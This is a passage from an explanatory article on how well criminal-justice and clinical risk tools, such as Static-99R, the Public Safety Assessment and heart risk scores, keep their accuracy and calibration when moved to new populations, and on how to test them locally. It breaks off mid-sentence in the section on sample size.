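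Static-99R's norms depend on which samples the developers include. *The 2015 Static-99R* describes an earlier revision that dropped a large sample from Bridgewater, which greatly reduced the high-risk group and widened the uncertainty around its rates. Its authors published alternative tables with the sample put back. The 2021 update of the routine norms made a smaller change. It lowered the five-year recidivism rate from 5.6% to 4.6% for a score of 2 and from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6.

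An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by reporting relative risk, which Helmus and colleagues consider reasonably stable across jurisdictions. For example, men with a score of 6 reoffend at about 3.8 times the rate of men with a score of 2. However, Helmus and colleagues also report that people tend to see a man as more dangerous when they read a ratio like this than when they read a reoffending rate such as 17.6%. Reporting relative risk may therefore be more likely to alarm a court.

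### Static-99R in everyday use

Researchers who score old files for a study are usually well trained and have no stake in the case, while probation officers and expert witnesses work under more pressure. Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work?* summarises a study of 4,433 men in British Columbia whom probation officers had assessed as part of their normal work. Static-99R ranked the men by risk moderately well, but fewer of them reoffended than the norms predicted. One of the samples behind the routine norms consists of federal prisoners from British Columbia, so norms can be wrong even in a province that contributed data to them.

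The same study pooled 15 tests of the scale in everyday use and found higher accuracy where officers had proper training. The most discouraging result came from Texas, where an early test on men screened for civil commitment, the group for whom the decision mattered most, gave an AUC of 0.57, only a little better than guessing. In commitment hearings, each side also hires its own expert, which creates a pressure on scoring that is absent in hospitals. According to Palo Alto University's summary, a randomised study found that experts' allegiance to the side that hired them affected Static-99R scores, though much less than it affected scores on a more subjective psychopathy scale.

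Australia provides a test further from the source population. *How Well Does the Static-99R Work with Australian Aboriginal Men*, from the Association for the Treatment and Prevention of Sexual Abuse, reports an AUC of 0.68 for Aboriginal men and 0.78 for other men. Its calibration results convert to O:E ratios of 0.76 and 0.88, so the routine norms overestimated risk in both groups, though chance could explain either overestimate. The study counted only reconvictions, and would have found somewhat more reoffending had it counted new charges.

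A low observed rate can also mislead when people have left the jurisdiction. Lee and Hanson warn that some immigrant groups in the United States seem to reoffend unusually rarely because the government has deported many of the men, who then cannot be arrested again in California. Once researchers removed deported men from the analysis, the rates for Latino men were similar to the norms. Recalibrating the tool to the raw figures would have made it less accurate.

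### A tool meant for every court

The developers of the PSA drew their cases from about 300 jurisdictions, hoping that one set of weights would work everywhere. Most local tests since then have measured how well its scores rank defendants. Kentucky's data helped build the tool, so a study there is the closest thing to a test in the tool's original setting. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that a 2018 Kentucky study found AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70. It also describes the results in San Francisco as adequate, although differences in charging and court procedure there forced changes in how the court used the tool.

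New Mexico began using the PSA in Bernalillo County in 2017, for felony cases only, and had extended it to 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. Severson and colleagues tested it in the First District, which includes Santa Fe, and the Thirteenth, which covers Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia counties. Multnomah County in Oregon, which contains Portland, adopted the tool in 2023. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, tested it there on 7,077 people charged with felonies or misdemeanours. The AUCs for the two main scores were:

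| Place and type of case | Missed court | New arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| Bernalillo County, felonies, 2017 to 2020 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| New Mexico, First District, felonies | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| New Mexico, Thirteenth District, felonies | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Multnomah County, all cases | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Multnomah County, misdemeanours | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Multnomah County, felonies | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A second study in Bernalillo County, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), used 22,387 felony cases. The tool's AUCs, including one for the violence flag, ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, so its performance there had stayed fairly stable.

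The PSA ranks people better than chance everywhere in the table, but the margin varies. When it predicts missed court dates for felony defendants, its margin above 0.5 is more than twice as large in the two New Mexico districts as in Multnomah County. Lovins and Magnuson suggest that felony cases may be harder to predict because they last longer, giving people more chances to miss a hearing. That may be true in Multnomah County, but the New Mexico results come entirely from felony cases, so felony cases are not hard to predict in every jurisdiction.

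In the Multnomah results, the AUC for new arrests is higher for all cases (0.66) than for misdemeanours (0.63) or felonies (0.59) alone. This can happen when the two groups have different scores and different arrest rates, because the pooled AUC also reflects how well the tool separates one group from the other. That separation doesn't help a judge who is deciding between two felony defendants. The New Mexico study shows a smaller difference of the same kind, with an AUC for missed court appearances of 0.713 in the pooled data and 0.704 and 0.700 in the separate districts.

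The verbal labels in these reports are less comparable than the numbers. In the Oregon report, Lovins and Magnuson call an AUC of 0.61 to 0.64 "acceptable". In the New Mexico report, Severson and colleagues use a scale on which 0.56 to 0.63 is poor and 0.64 to 0.70 is fair. Multnomah County's AUC of 0.63 for missed court appearances, which is acceptable in the Oregon report, would be poor on the New Mexico scale.

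### What a PSA score means in different places

The PSA does not give probabilities, so there is no predicted rate to check against the observed one. But researchers can compare what happened to people with the same score in different places:

| Outcome and score | New Mexico, two districts | Multnomah County |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court, score of 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Missed court, score of 5 | 50.0% | 43.6% |
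| Missed court, score of 6 | 51.5% | 43.2% |
| New arrest or charge, score of 1 | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| New arrest or charge, score of 6 | 40.4% | 32.4% |

These differences are much smaller than the sevenfold range for Static-99R. A court that expected about nine in ten people with the lowest scores to succeed would have been nearly right in both places. The rates differ more at the top of the scale, partly because the Multnomah County study counts a new arrest only if it leads to a jail booking, while the New Mexico study counts any new arrest or charge. Both studies cover only people whom a court released.

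In both places, people who scored 6 on the scale for missing court were not significantly more likely to miss court than people who scored 5. Both sets of results therefore offer little support for imposing stricter conditions at 6 than at 5.

Statewide averages can hide local differences. In the First District, 35.0% of people missed court, compared with 21.1% in the Thirteenth. Scores in the First District are about half a point higher on average, and each point goes with roughly eight more missed appearances per 100 people, so the scores account for only about four of the 14 percentage points between the districts. This estimate is rough because the average scores cover everyone assessed, not only the people in the test. Still, it suggests that the same score means a higher risk of a missed hearing in the First District, around Santa Fe, than in the neighboring Thirteenth, under the same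 state law.

The PSA has been tested locally in only three of the 12 New Mexico districts that use it, counting Bernalillo County. Judges in the other nine rely on results from elsewhere. Severson and colleagues received 53,268 cases from six districts but could use only 10,872, about a fifth. Jails had lost or never produced release logs for at least 40% of cases, and some logs were handwritten or too badly scanned for software to read. Without readable logs, the researchers could not tell when a person had been free to miss court or commit a crime. They also lacked race or ethnicity data for 65% of the people in the final sample, so they could not test whether the tool worked equally well for different groups.

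The New Mexico studies also give some evidence on whether the PSA's weights suit the state. The tool gives up to four points for missed hearings in the past two years and only one for older ones. That weighting fit Bernalillo County, where recent missed hearings had a stronger correlation with missing court again (0.22) than older ones did (0.15). In the other two districts, two machine-learning models ranked older missed hearings as the most important predictor and recent ones among the least. Age was the top predictor of new crime in those districts, but Severson and colleagues report that the tool's age factors had almost no relationship with new crime in Bernalillo County.

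Changing the weights on this basis would be premature, because importance rankings of this kind can be unstable when predictors overlap, as recent and older missed hearings do. But the pattern resembles Helmus and Thornton's finding for Static-99R that the predictive strength of individual items varied from place to place while the total score remained predictive.

### The violence flag

The PSA's flag for new violent offences has done badly in every local test described here. Its AUC was 0.57 in the first Bernalillo County study, 0.58 in the two New Mexico districts and 0.52 in Multnomah County, where it was barely better than chance at ranking defendants.

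The flag picks out a group with a higher average risk. In the New Mexico districts, 12.7% of flagged people were accused of a new violent offence, compared with 4.7% of the rest. In Multnomah County, the figures were 10.1% and 5.8%. But about nine in ten flagged people had no new violent arrest or charge. Based on the published rates, the flag caught only a little over a quarter of the people who had one in New Mexico, and about one in nine in Multnomah County.

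When the predicted outcome is rare, most of a risk tool's flags are likely to be false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 60% of people who will reoffend and 30% of those who won't. If 40% of the population reoffends, 57% of the flagged people will do so. If only 5% reoffends, the figure drops to under 10%, although the tool separates the two groups as well as before. A court that uses a flag developed in a place with more violence should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms.

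Multnomah County calculated the flag from the start, using its own list of violent offences, but sensibly kept the result out of the reports that judges see until someone had tested it. After the test, Lovins and Magnuson advised the county to keep withholding the flag but to retain the other two scores, which it uses to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whether to release them. The study therefore supported using two parts of the PSA but not the third, a difference that calling the whole tool "validated" would have hidden.

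### Other tools and other countries

The evidence is thinner for the many other tools that courts use. In independent studies of 11 tools commonly used at sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Most studies of these tools reported only the AUC, so a judge who reads that a defendant has a 30% risk usually can't know whether that figure was accurate outside the jurisdiction where the tool was developed.

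The Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used scale for predicting reoffending in general, has produced AUCs from 0.48, among 85 people in Germany with a migration background, to 0.77, among 56 people in the United States. These samples are too small to show that the scale works in North America and fails in Europe, since the uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlap.

Chance is less likely to explain the variation in Static-99R's results, since its AUC was 0.55 in a sample of 399 Canadians and 0.82 in a sample of 338 Americans. Static-99R may rank men consistently on average, but these results and the one from Texas show that it can perform much worse than average at a particular site. Canada had supplied more of the scale's samples than any other country, so the low AUC there shows that a familiar setting does not guarantee good performance.

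### Who does the testing

Many of the people who test these tools also designed them. ACSOL's *Risk assessment tools plagued by ‘authorship bias,’ study finds* describes a meta-analysis of 104 samples with 30,165 people, in which studies by a tool's designers found about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. ACSOL campaigns for the rights of people on sex offence registries, so it has an interest in this finding. The doubling must also refer to a measure other than the AUC, because doubling an AUC of 0.65 would exceed the maximum of 1. But studies of sentencing tools also reported better results when the developers were among the authors or the sample was small.

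By contrast, the 15 field tests of Static-99R showed no better results when one of the scale's developers had taken part in the study. However, Helmus and Hanson, who helped to develop the scale, co-wrote that analysis, so it is not fully independent. Both findings could be right, because Static-99R has simple items that leave little room for judgement, and a designer's influence may matter more for tools that are harder to score. Designers may also get better results legitimately, by training their assessors well. In that case, their figures show how the tool performs under good conditions, and a court whose assessors have less training should expect worse results.

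The main defence of these tools is that they predict outcomes more accurately than professional judgement alone. Lovins and Magnuson make this argument for pretrial tools, citing a 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of studies that compared the two directly. Severson and colleagues make the same argument. If judges' predictions score 0.55, a tool that scores 0.63 is an improvement, even though most heart risk scores do better. Judges deciding about release have to predict outcomes whether or not they use a tool.

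This is a good argument for a modest ranking tool, but an average advantage over unaided judgement does not show that a tool beats the judges in a particular court. Neither the New Mexico nor the Multnomah study measured how well local judges predict. The argument also gives little support to the violence flag in Portland, which was barely better than chance. The county was already using a pretrial tool, so the alternative to the PSA there was not unaided judgement. It switched largely because the old tool required an interview with each person in jail, and staff did not have time to interview everyone.

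## Why performance changes between populations

Multnomah County could judge the PSA only once it had outcomes for thousands of people. A court or hospital still deciding whether to adopt a tool has no such outcomes, but it can compare its own defendants or patients with the source population. The table lists the usual reasons performance changes, what to compare for each, and which measures each is most likely to affect.

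| Possible cause | What to compare beforehand | What it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Average and spread of the predictors and of the predicted risks | AUC |
| Base rate | Local figures on how common the outcome is | O:E ratio |
| Recording of predictors | Definitions, equipment, and who fills in each item | O:E ratio, slope, sometimes AUC |
| Recording of the outcome | Definitions, and how thoroughly anyone looks for it | O:E ratio, and what the score means |
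| Effects of predictors | Treatments, laws and routines that could make a predictor matter more or less | AUC and slope |
| Overfitting | Number of outcomes in the source data, and the slope on held-out source data | Slope and AUC |

Overfitting is a fault in the model rather than a difference between populations, but it also worsens performance on new people. Several of these causes can act at once.

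### Narrower and wider case mix

A model ranks people better when their risks differ more. For example, suppose two clinics both have a base rate of 30%. At the first, half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half have a true risk of 50%. At the second, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 40%. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk is perfectly calibrated at both clinics, but its AUC is 0.74 at the first and 0.62 at the second.

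A fall in AUC from 0.74 to 0.62 could therefore mean that the model is wrong for the new patients, or only that they resemble each other more. The model-based c-statistic helps to separate these explanations. It is the AUC that a model would have in the new population if all its predicted risks there were correct:

$$c_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \hat p_i (1-\hat p_j)\, I_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} \hat p_i (1-\hat p_j)}$$

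The term $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_j)$ is the predicted chance that patient $i$ has the outcome and patient $j$ does not. $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the model gives $i$ the higher risk, ½ if the risks are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use observed outcomes, so a hospital can apply it as soon as it has run the model on its own patients. If the published AUC is 0.80 and the model-based AUC is 0.70, the hospital should expect about 0.70 even if the predicted risks are correct for its patients. Even 0.70 may be too high if the predictions are too extreme, because they then exaggerate how much patients' risks differ.

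Gulati and colleagues calculated this figure when they tested heart risk models on trial data. The models' median AUC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 in the trials, and the median of the calculated figure was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects case mix, and the further drop to 0.64 reflects errors in the models.

Taken at face value, these medians imply that case mix accounts for two-thirds of the loss. Gulati and colleagues put the share at about half. The two figures can differ because the split calculated from the medians need not match the typical split within each test. Van Calster and colleagues cite the same study but give one third, apparently because they counted the drop from 0.68 to 0.64 as the case-mix part. Half is probably the best figure to use. The share also varied by disease. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies), the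 medians were 0.76, 0.71 and 0.70, so almost all of the loss came from case mix.

Case mix can also widen, which raises the AUC. Case mix varies even between places that seem similar. In the ovarian tumour study described earlier, mean patient age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and Van Calster and colleagues note that ages and tumour sizes differed even among specialist cancer centres in Italy.

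### Base rates and the direction of cause

Medical tests and the PSA's violence flag both give a larger share of false alarms when the outcome is rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). If 20% of 1,000 people have the disease, the test flags 160 of the 200 who have it and 160 of the other 800, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. If only 5% have it, the test flags 40 of the 50 who have it and 190 of the other 950, so a positive result is right about 17% of the time. A doctor who still reads a positive result as a 50% chance of disease will overestimate the risk about threefold.

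van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, sets out when this kind of change should be expected. Write $X$ for a person's features and $Y$ for the outcome. Discrimination depends on how the features of people with the outcome differ from those of people without it, which is $P(X \mid Y)$. Calibration depends on how often people with given features have the outcome, which is $P(Y \mid X)$. Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. What happens next depends on whether the features or the outcome is the cause.

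In prognosis, the features are usually causes of a later outcome. A diabetes clinic sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor does, but a 60-year-old smoker with diabetes should have the same ten-year risk of a heart attack at either. Moving a model between the two changes the mix of patients, $P(X)$, but not the risk for a given patient, $P(Y \mid X)$, so the model stays calibrated but its AUC changes.

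In diagnosis, the outcome usually causes the predictors, because the disease produces the symptoms or test results. A larger share of patients have strokes at a stroke centre than at an ordinary hospital, but a stroke should look the same on a brain scan at both. Moving a model between them therefore changes $P(Y)$ but not $P(X \mid Y)$. The AUC stays the same, but calibration fails as in the 20% and 5% example.

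If a third factor causes both, neither property is safe. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, since smoking causes both.

The result for prognosis holds only if the new population contains no kinds of people who were absent from the source, and if the model was already right for every kind of person. The heart attack model with a slope of 0.72, for instance, overestimated risk mainly above 20%. It would be worse calibrated at a hospital with more patients in that range, even if nothing else had changed.

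Van Amsterdam also concludes, contrary to the usual reading of validation studies, that if both the AUC and calibration stay the same at a new site, the site was probably too similar to the old one to be much of a test. The evidence of robustness is stronger if one of them changes as the theory predicts and the other stays the same.

### Why prognostic tools lose calibration anyway

Heart scores and court tools often keep their ability to rank people but lose calibration, the opposite of what this reasoning implies. Static-99R's ranking was fairly stable across samples, but the reoffending rates for a given score were not. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals that kept an AUC of about 0.75 for years while increasingly overestimating risk.

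The theorem covers only changes in the features, so this does not refute it but suggests that the risk of people with the same features changed as well. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* lists differences in care, treatment and the timing of diagnosis as common reasons. Better treatment lowers risk among people with the same age, cholesterol and blood pressure. Screening finds some diseases earlier, so patients with the same recorded diagnosis have longer to live. If a change lowers everyone's odds by the same proportion, the O:E ratio falls but the slope stays close to 1, which is roughly the pattern in the older heart scores.

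Van Amsterdam checked the theory against the Tufts registry and found that the relative change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the check is weak because only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and these covered only 11 models. The registry data also had no usable measure of calibration, so he could test only half of the theory. Reviews of diagnostic tests also find that sensitivity and specificity change with the base rate, which shouldn't happen if disease simply causes the symptoms used to diagnose it. Van Amsterdam accepts that many diagnostic models mix symptoms with causes of disease, such as age.

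Better evidence for the diagnostic half comes from 12 studies, with 10,014 patients in total, of a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The results in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* convert to an average O:E ratio of 0.98, with a prediction interval from 0.37 to 2.63. The interval for the AUC was much narrower, from 0.64 to 0.73. A hospital could have predicted quite well that the model would be mediocre at ranking patients by risk, but could hardly have predicted whether its risk estimates would be too high or too low.

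The theory helps evaluators decide what to investigate. If a prognostic tool's AUC falls at a new site but its calibration holds, a different case mix is a likely and fairly harmless explanation. If its calibration fails, they should look for a change in treatment, detection or record-keeping.

### Predictors that stand for something else

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained an image model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. It had an AUC of 0.78 on other X-rays from the same hospitals. The researchers then compared each fracture with a non-fracture image from a similar patient, and made the match stricter in steps:

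| What the matched images had in common | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, a recent fall and pain | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables, including the scanner and the urgency of the order | 0.52 |

When patients with and without fractures were matched on personal traits and hospital procedures, the model did no better than chance. It had apparently been detecting signs in the image of who the patient was and how the hospital had handled the case, rather than fractures. Image models could identify the scanner almost perfectly, and information about hospital procedures predicted fractures better without any image (0.89) than the image did alone. Doctors probably send patients with suspected fractures to particular machines and mark their orders as urgent. That connection would not hold at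 a hospital with different machines or routines.

The study does not show how far the AUC would fall elsewhere, since every image came from one health system. The drop to 0.67 is less worrying than the drop to 0.52, because old age and a recent fall are real risk factors that would still matter in another hospital. Not all image models have this fault. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar check on a model from Adelaide, with fewer variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. Its developers had used more images and cropped them to the hip joint.

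A risk model can also rely on doctors' suspicions, as it can on the scanner used. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a test in which an early version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47 when predictions made after staff had shown signs of planning treatment were excluded. Part of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from records of what doctors already suspected, and its performance may change in a hospital where doctors order tests at different times.

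### Predictors and outcomes that people record differently

Differences in how routine measurements are taken can also affect a model's performance. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, point out that researchers often average several careful blood pressure readings, while a busy clinic may not follow the protocol. Hurried readings contain more random error, so they vary more than patients' real blood pressures, and the predicted risks become too extreme. If random error makes up a fifth of the variation in a clinic's readings, a model that used only blood pressure would have a calibration slope of about 0.8.

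Errors also arise in the reverse case, where researchers built the model on hurried readings and the clinic measures carefully. The calibration slope would then be about 1.25, and the better measurements would improve the ranking of patients but make their predicted probabilities less accurate. A device that reads every patient too high by the same amount raises all the predicted risks but doesn't change their order.

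Some items depend on who fills in the form. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on the clinician. Clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked more thoroughly than others. Outcome labels can be just as uncertain. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on only 52. A model's error rate on such images depends partly on which radiologist labelled them.

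### Arrests, releases and bail reform

This problem is harder for courts because they rarely observe offending directly and rely on records of arrests, charges and convictions, which also depend on what police and prosecutors do. Suppose 20% of released people commit a new offence in each of two towns, but police arrest half of them in one town and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates would be 10% and 5%. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests in the first town would have an O:E ratio of 0.5 in the second, even though people there reoffend just as often.

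Adjusting the tool to local arrests would correct its predictions of arrest, but it would also give judges the false impression that people in the second town are half as dangerous. Uneven policing within a town is even harder to detect. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents collect longer records, which raise their scores. They are also arrested more often afterwards, which makes the scores seem accurate. The AUC may therefore look good, and more validation against arrest records cannot reveal the problem.

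Courts also see outcomes only for people they release. Suppose judges detain 40 of 100 people with the same score for reasons the score leaves out, such as threats to a witness. If 12 of the 60 released people are arrested again, the recorded rearrest rate is 20%. If 16 of the detained people would also have been arrested again if released, the true rate for that score is 28%. A court that releases nearly everyone should then expect 28%, but nobody can confirm this from the old records because the 40 people were in jail. The PSA's source data include only released defendants, so its scores have this uncertainty in every court that releases more or fewer people than the source courts did.

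Bail reform can make a tool built on earlier cases predict too many failures, meaning missed court dates or new arrests. If a county starts to send court reminders, helps people with transport, or stops arresting them for minor offences, fewer people at each score will fail, and judges who rely on the tool may impose conditions that people no longer need. But reform can also raise the failure rate if it releases people whom judges used to detain as dangerous. Releasing people who were held only because they could not afford bail may not change the rate for a given score. A court therefore needs to list what has changed since the years that the source data cover, and whether each change would raise or lower the rate.

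### Predictors whose effects differ, and overfitting

A predictor can matter more in one place than another even when it is recorded the same way everywhere. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) use a simplified model of Alzheimer's disease to show how this can happen with APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. In their model, a person develops the disease only if they have either the variant or some alternative cause, and certain other causes are also present.

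Suppose 30% of people have the further causes and 15% have an alternative to the variant. Carriers then have a risk of 30%, and non-carriers have a risk of 4.5% (15% of 30%), so carriers' risk is 6.7 times as high. In another population, where the shares are 40% and 20%, the risks are 40% and 8%, and the ratio is 5. The variant works the same way in both populations, but its apparent effect differs because the other causes are more common in the second.

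The example also shows the limits of correcting for the base rate. The disease is more common in the second population (17.6% against 10.9%). A doctor there who used the original figures would estimate carriers' risk at 30%. The standard correction, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, gives 43%. The true risk is 40%, so the correction brings the estimate much closer but overshoots. Sadatsafavi and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and the correction could do worse with other numbers.

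The same predictor can have different effects in different populations. The effect of a blood marker may depend on the stage of a cancer or on the drugs a patient takes. In the New Mexico studies, old missed hearings seemed to matter more in some districts than in others. These differences are hard to find in advance because finding them requires local outcome data, but a court or hospital can at least ask whether its procedures or treatments would weaken a predictor the tool uses.

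Overfitting is easier to anticipate because internal validation can detect it. An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, so its calibration slope is below 1 in any population. If the developers report a slope of 0.7 in their own population, a new hospital should expect a slope no higher than that. A difference between the populations is a more likely cause than overfitting if the developers report 0.98 and the hospital finds 0.7.

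### When a result may be carried over

Lists of things that might go wrong do not say when it is safe to rely on a result. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they try to state the assumptions openly. They wrote about the effects of treatments, so their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. Write $x$ for the treatment, $y$ for the outcome, $z$ for age and a star for New York. The formula is

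$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The symbol $do(x)$ means that someone sets the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who chose it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. If a drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 younger people and 6 per 100 older people, it prevents 3.2 deaths per 100 people in a city where 30% are older and 4 per 100 where half are.

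This is valid only if age accounts for every relevant difference. Let $S$ stand for whatever differs between the cities. Pearl and Bareinboim require that

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, S) = P(y \mid do(x), z)$$

so that, among people of the same age who get the same treatment, it makes no difference which city they live in. Researchers must also have measured $z$ in both places, and for this formula the treatment must not affect it. For a risk model, which predicts outcomes without setting a treatment, the corresponding condition is

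$$P^*(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

for every set of features $x$ that occurs in the target population. Here $x$ stands for the model's predictors. The condition holds if the populations differ only in how common those features are. It fails if, for example, the hospitals treat similar patients differently and the model leaves treatment out.

Data on features alone cannot show whether this is true. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with age. If New Yorkers have better language skills because they are older, the trial result needs adjusting, but not if they are the same age and learned the language sooner. The recorded skills could be identical in both cases, so someone has to know why the two populations' skills differ. The same problem arises when a court's defendants have longer arrest records than those in the source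 courts, since the difference could reflect more offending or more policing.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method depends on this background knowledge. The method is useful to a hospital or court because its users must state which differences they are assuming away. If they have reason to think every process differs, they cannot reuse any results from elsewhere and must start from local data.

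### Measuring how similar two populations are

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They built models from patient records at each of six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan, then tested them at other hospitals in the group. Among patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, models from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 35 points in Graz.

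Differences in patient outcomes explain much of this. About 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were alive without a recurrence after five years, compared with about 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. If researchers had tested the models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, they might have concluded that the models worked everywhere. Across all pairs of hospitals in this group, the difference in five-year survival without recurrence correlated with calibration error at 0.80. This is partly arithmetic, because a model built where most patients relapse will usually predict too many relapses where most do not. Comparing hospitals this way requires some outcome data, but only an average, which a hospital may have from its own records before it runs any model.

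A model may not be useful in a new population even if that population is similar to the original one. A model from Graz was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave most patients there a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide whom to treat was hardly better than treating everyone.

A hospital with no outcome data can still compare its patients' predictor values with those of the source population, on which the risk model was developed. Usually this means training a simple model to predict which population each patient came from. An AUC near 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance. But this requires patient records from both places, which developers often can't share. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) instead used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs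 them. They trained it only on source patients, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patients badly, and the size of the error measures how unusual a patient is. Developers can share the network without sharing the records.

The researchers tested this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. Each hospital in turn served as the new site for a model built at the other four. Every time, predictions of death within 30 days had larger errors for patients unlike those used to build the model. At three hospitals, the model's poor overall performance mostly disappeared once the researchers weighted the patients to resemble those used to build it. At a fourth it did not, which suggests a problem beyond differences in the recorded case mix.

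However, some of the gap may have nothing to do with the model. Azizmalayeri and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Even when every predicted risk is correct, the score is worse if deaths are more common. It is about 0.03 if everyone's risk is 3%, and 0.09 if everyone's risk is 10%. If unusual patients are also sicker, the model will score worse on them even if it estimates their risk correctly.

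Comparing predictors can't detect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, such as one caused by a better treatment that the records leave out. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a method that accounts for this uncertainty when choosing between an existing survival model and a possible replacement. The hospital states how far the two populations might differ, and the method calculates a range for the difference in accuracy between the models. If the range doesn't clearly favour either model, the hospital defers the decision. Choi and colleagues warn that the ranges can be too narrow, especially when the source sample is small or many patients' outcomes are still unknown, so even a clear preference is provisional until local outcomes are available.

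## Testing a tool where it will be used

Comparing two populations can suggest how a tool might go wrong in a new place, but only local outcomes can show whether it does. A court or hospital collects those outcomes in a local validation, and the choices it makes before seeing any results largely determine how much anyone learns.

### Deciding what to test

A county should first write down how it will use the tool, because that determines whether it needs to test only how the tool ranks people or also the predicted risks near its decision threshold. It should then specify which people the test covers, which outcome it counts and how long it follows people.

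The choice of outcome can change the result a great deal. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023) reports a test of the PSA in Sonoma County on 1,761 bookings that ended in release before trial. The test compared the same score with three measures of new crime:

| What counted as new crime | Share of bookings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 47.5% | 0.73 |
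| An arrest that led to charges | 17.4% | 0.66 |
| An arrest that led to a conviction | 12.8% | 0.66 |

An analyst who picked the outcome after seeing these results could make the tool look better or worse at will.

The people in the test should resemble the people the county will use the tool on. Sonoma's data came from the pandemic, when many people left custody without an assessment. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, thinks Sonoma's sample very probably differed from the usual one. The test also left out cases that were still open when data collection ended, so it contains too many cases that finished quickly.

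Next, the county freezes the tool's points, cut-offs and treatment of missing answers until the test is over, because otherwise the result would apply to a mixture of versions. Riley and colleagues advise calculating the predictions with code instead of by hand. If the developers say how to handle missing answers, the test should follow their method. Most developers don't, so the county has to choose a method and keep it when the tool is in use.

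Staff should collect the data as they will in everyday use, with the information available when they make the decision. Whoever records the outcomes should not know the scores, since they might search harder for failures among people with high scores. Old records are quicker to use, but they don't show how people who were detained would have behaved if released. Advancing Pretrial, APPR's website, describes a study that scored 6,437 past bookings in Pierce County, Washington, where 36% of the people booked had been detained.

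A hospital or court can also run the tool in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, recommend this after a first test on past data. Van Calster and colleagues describe how a useful model can make its own predictions wrong, and silent mode avoids this problem because staff can't act on predictions they don't see. If a court sends someone extra reminders because of a high score, and they turn up, the tool will seem to have overestimated their risk.

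### How many people a test needs

The usual rule of thumb is that a validation sample should include at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from resampling studies such as Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*. Many validations include fewer than 100. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, cite a review in which 79% of published validations of COVID-19 models fell below that number.

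The rule counts events because they largely determine how precise the O:E ratio is. If $N$ people take part and a share $\phi$ of them have the outcome, the standard error of the ratio on the log scale is approximately

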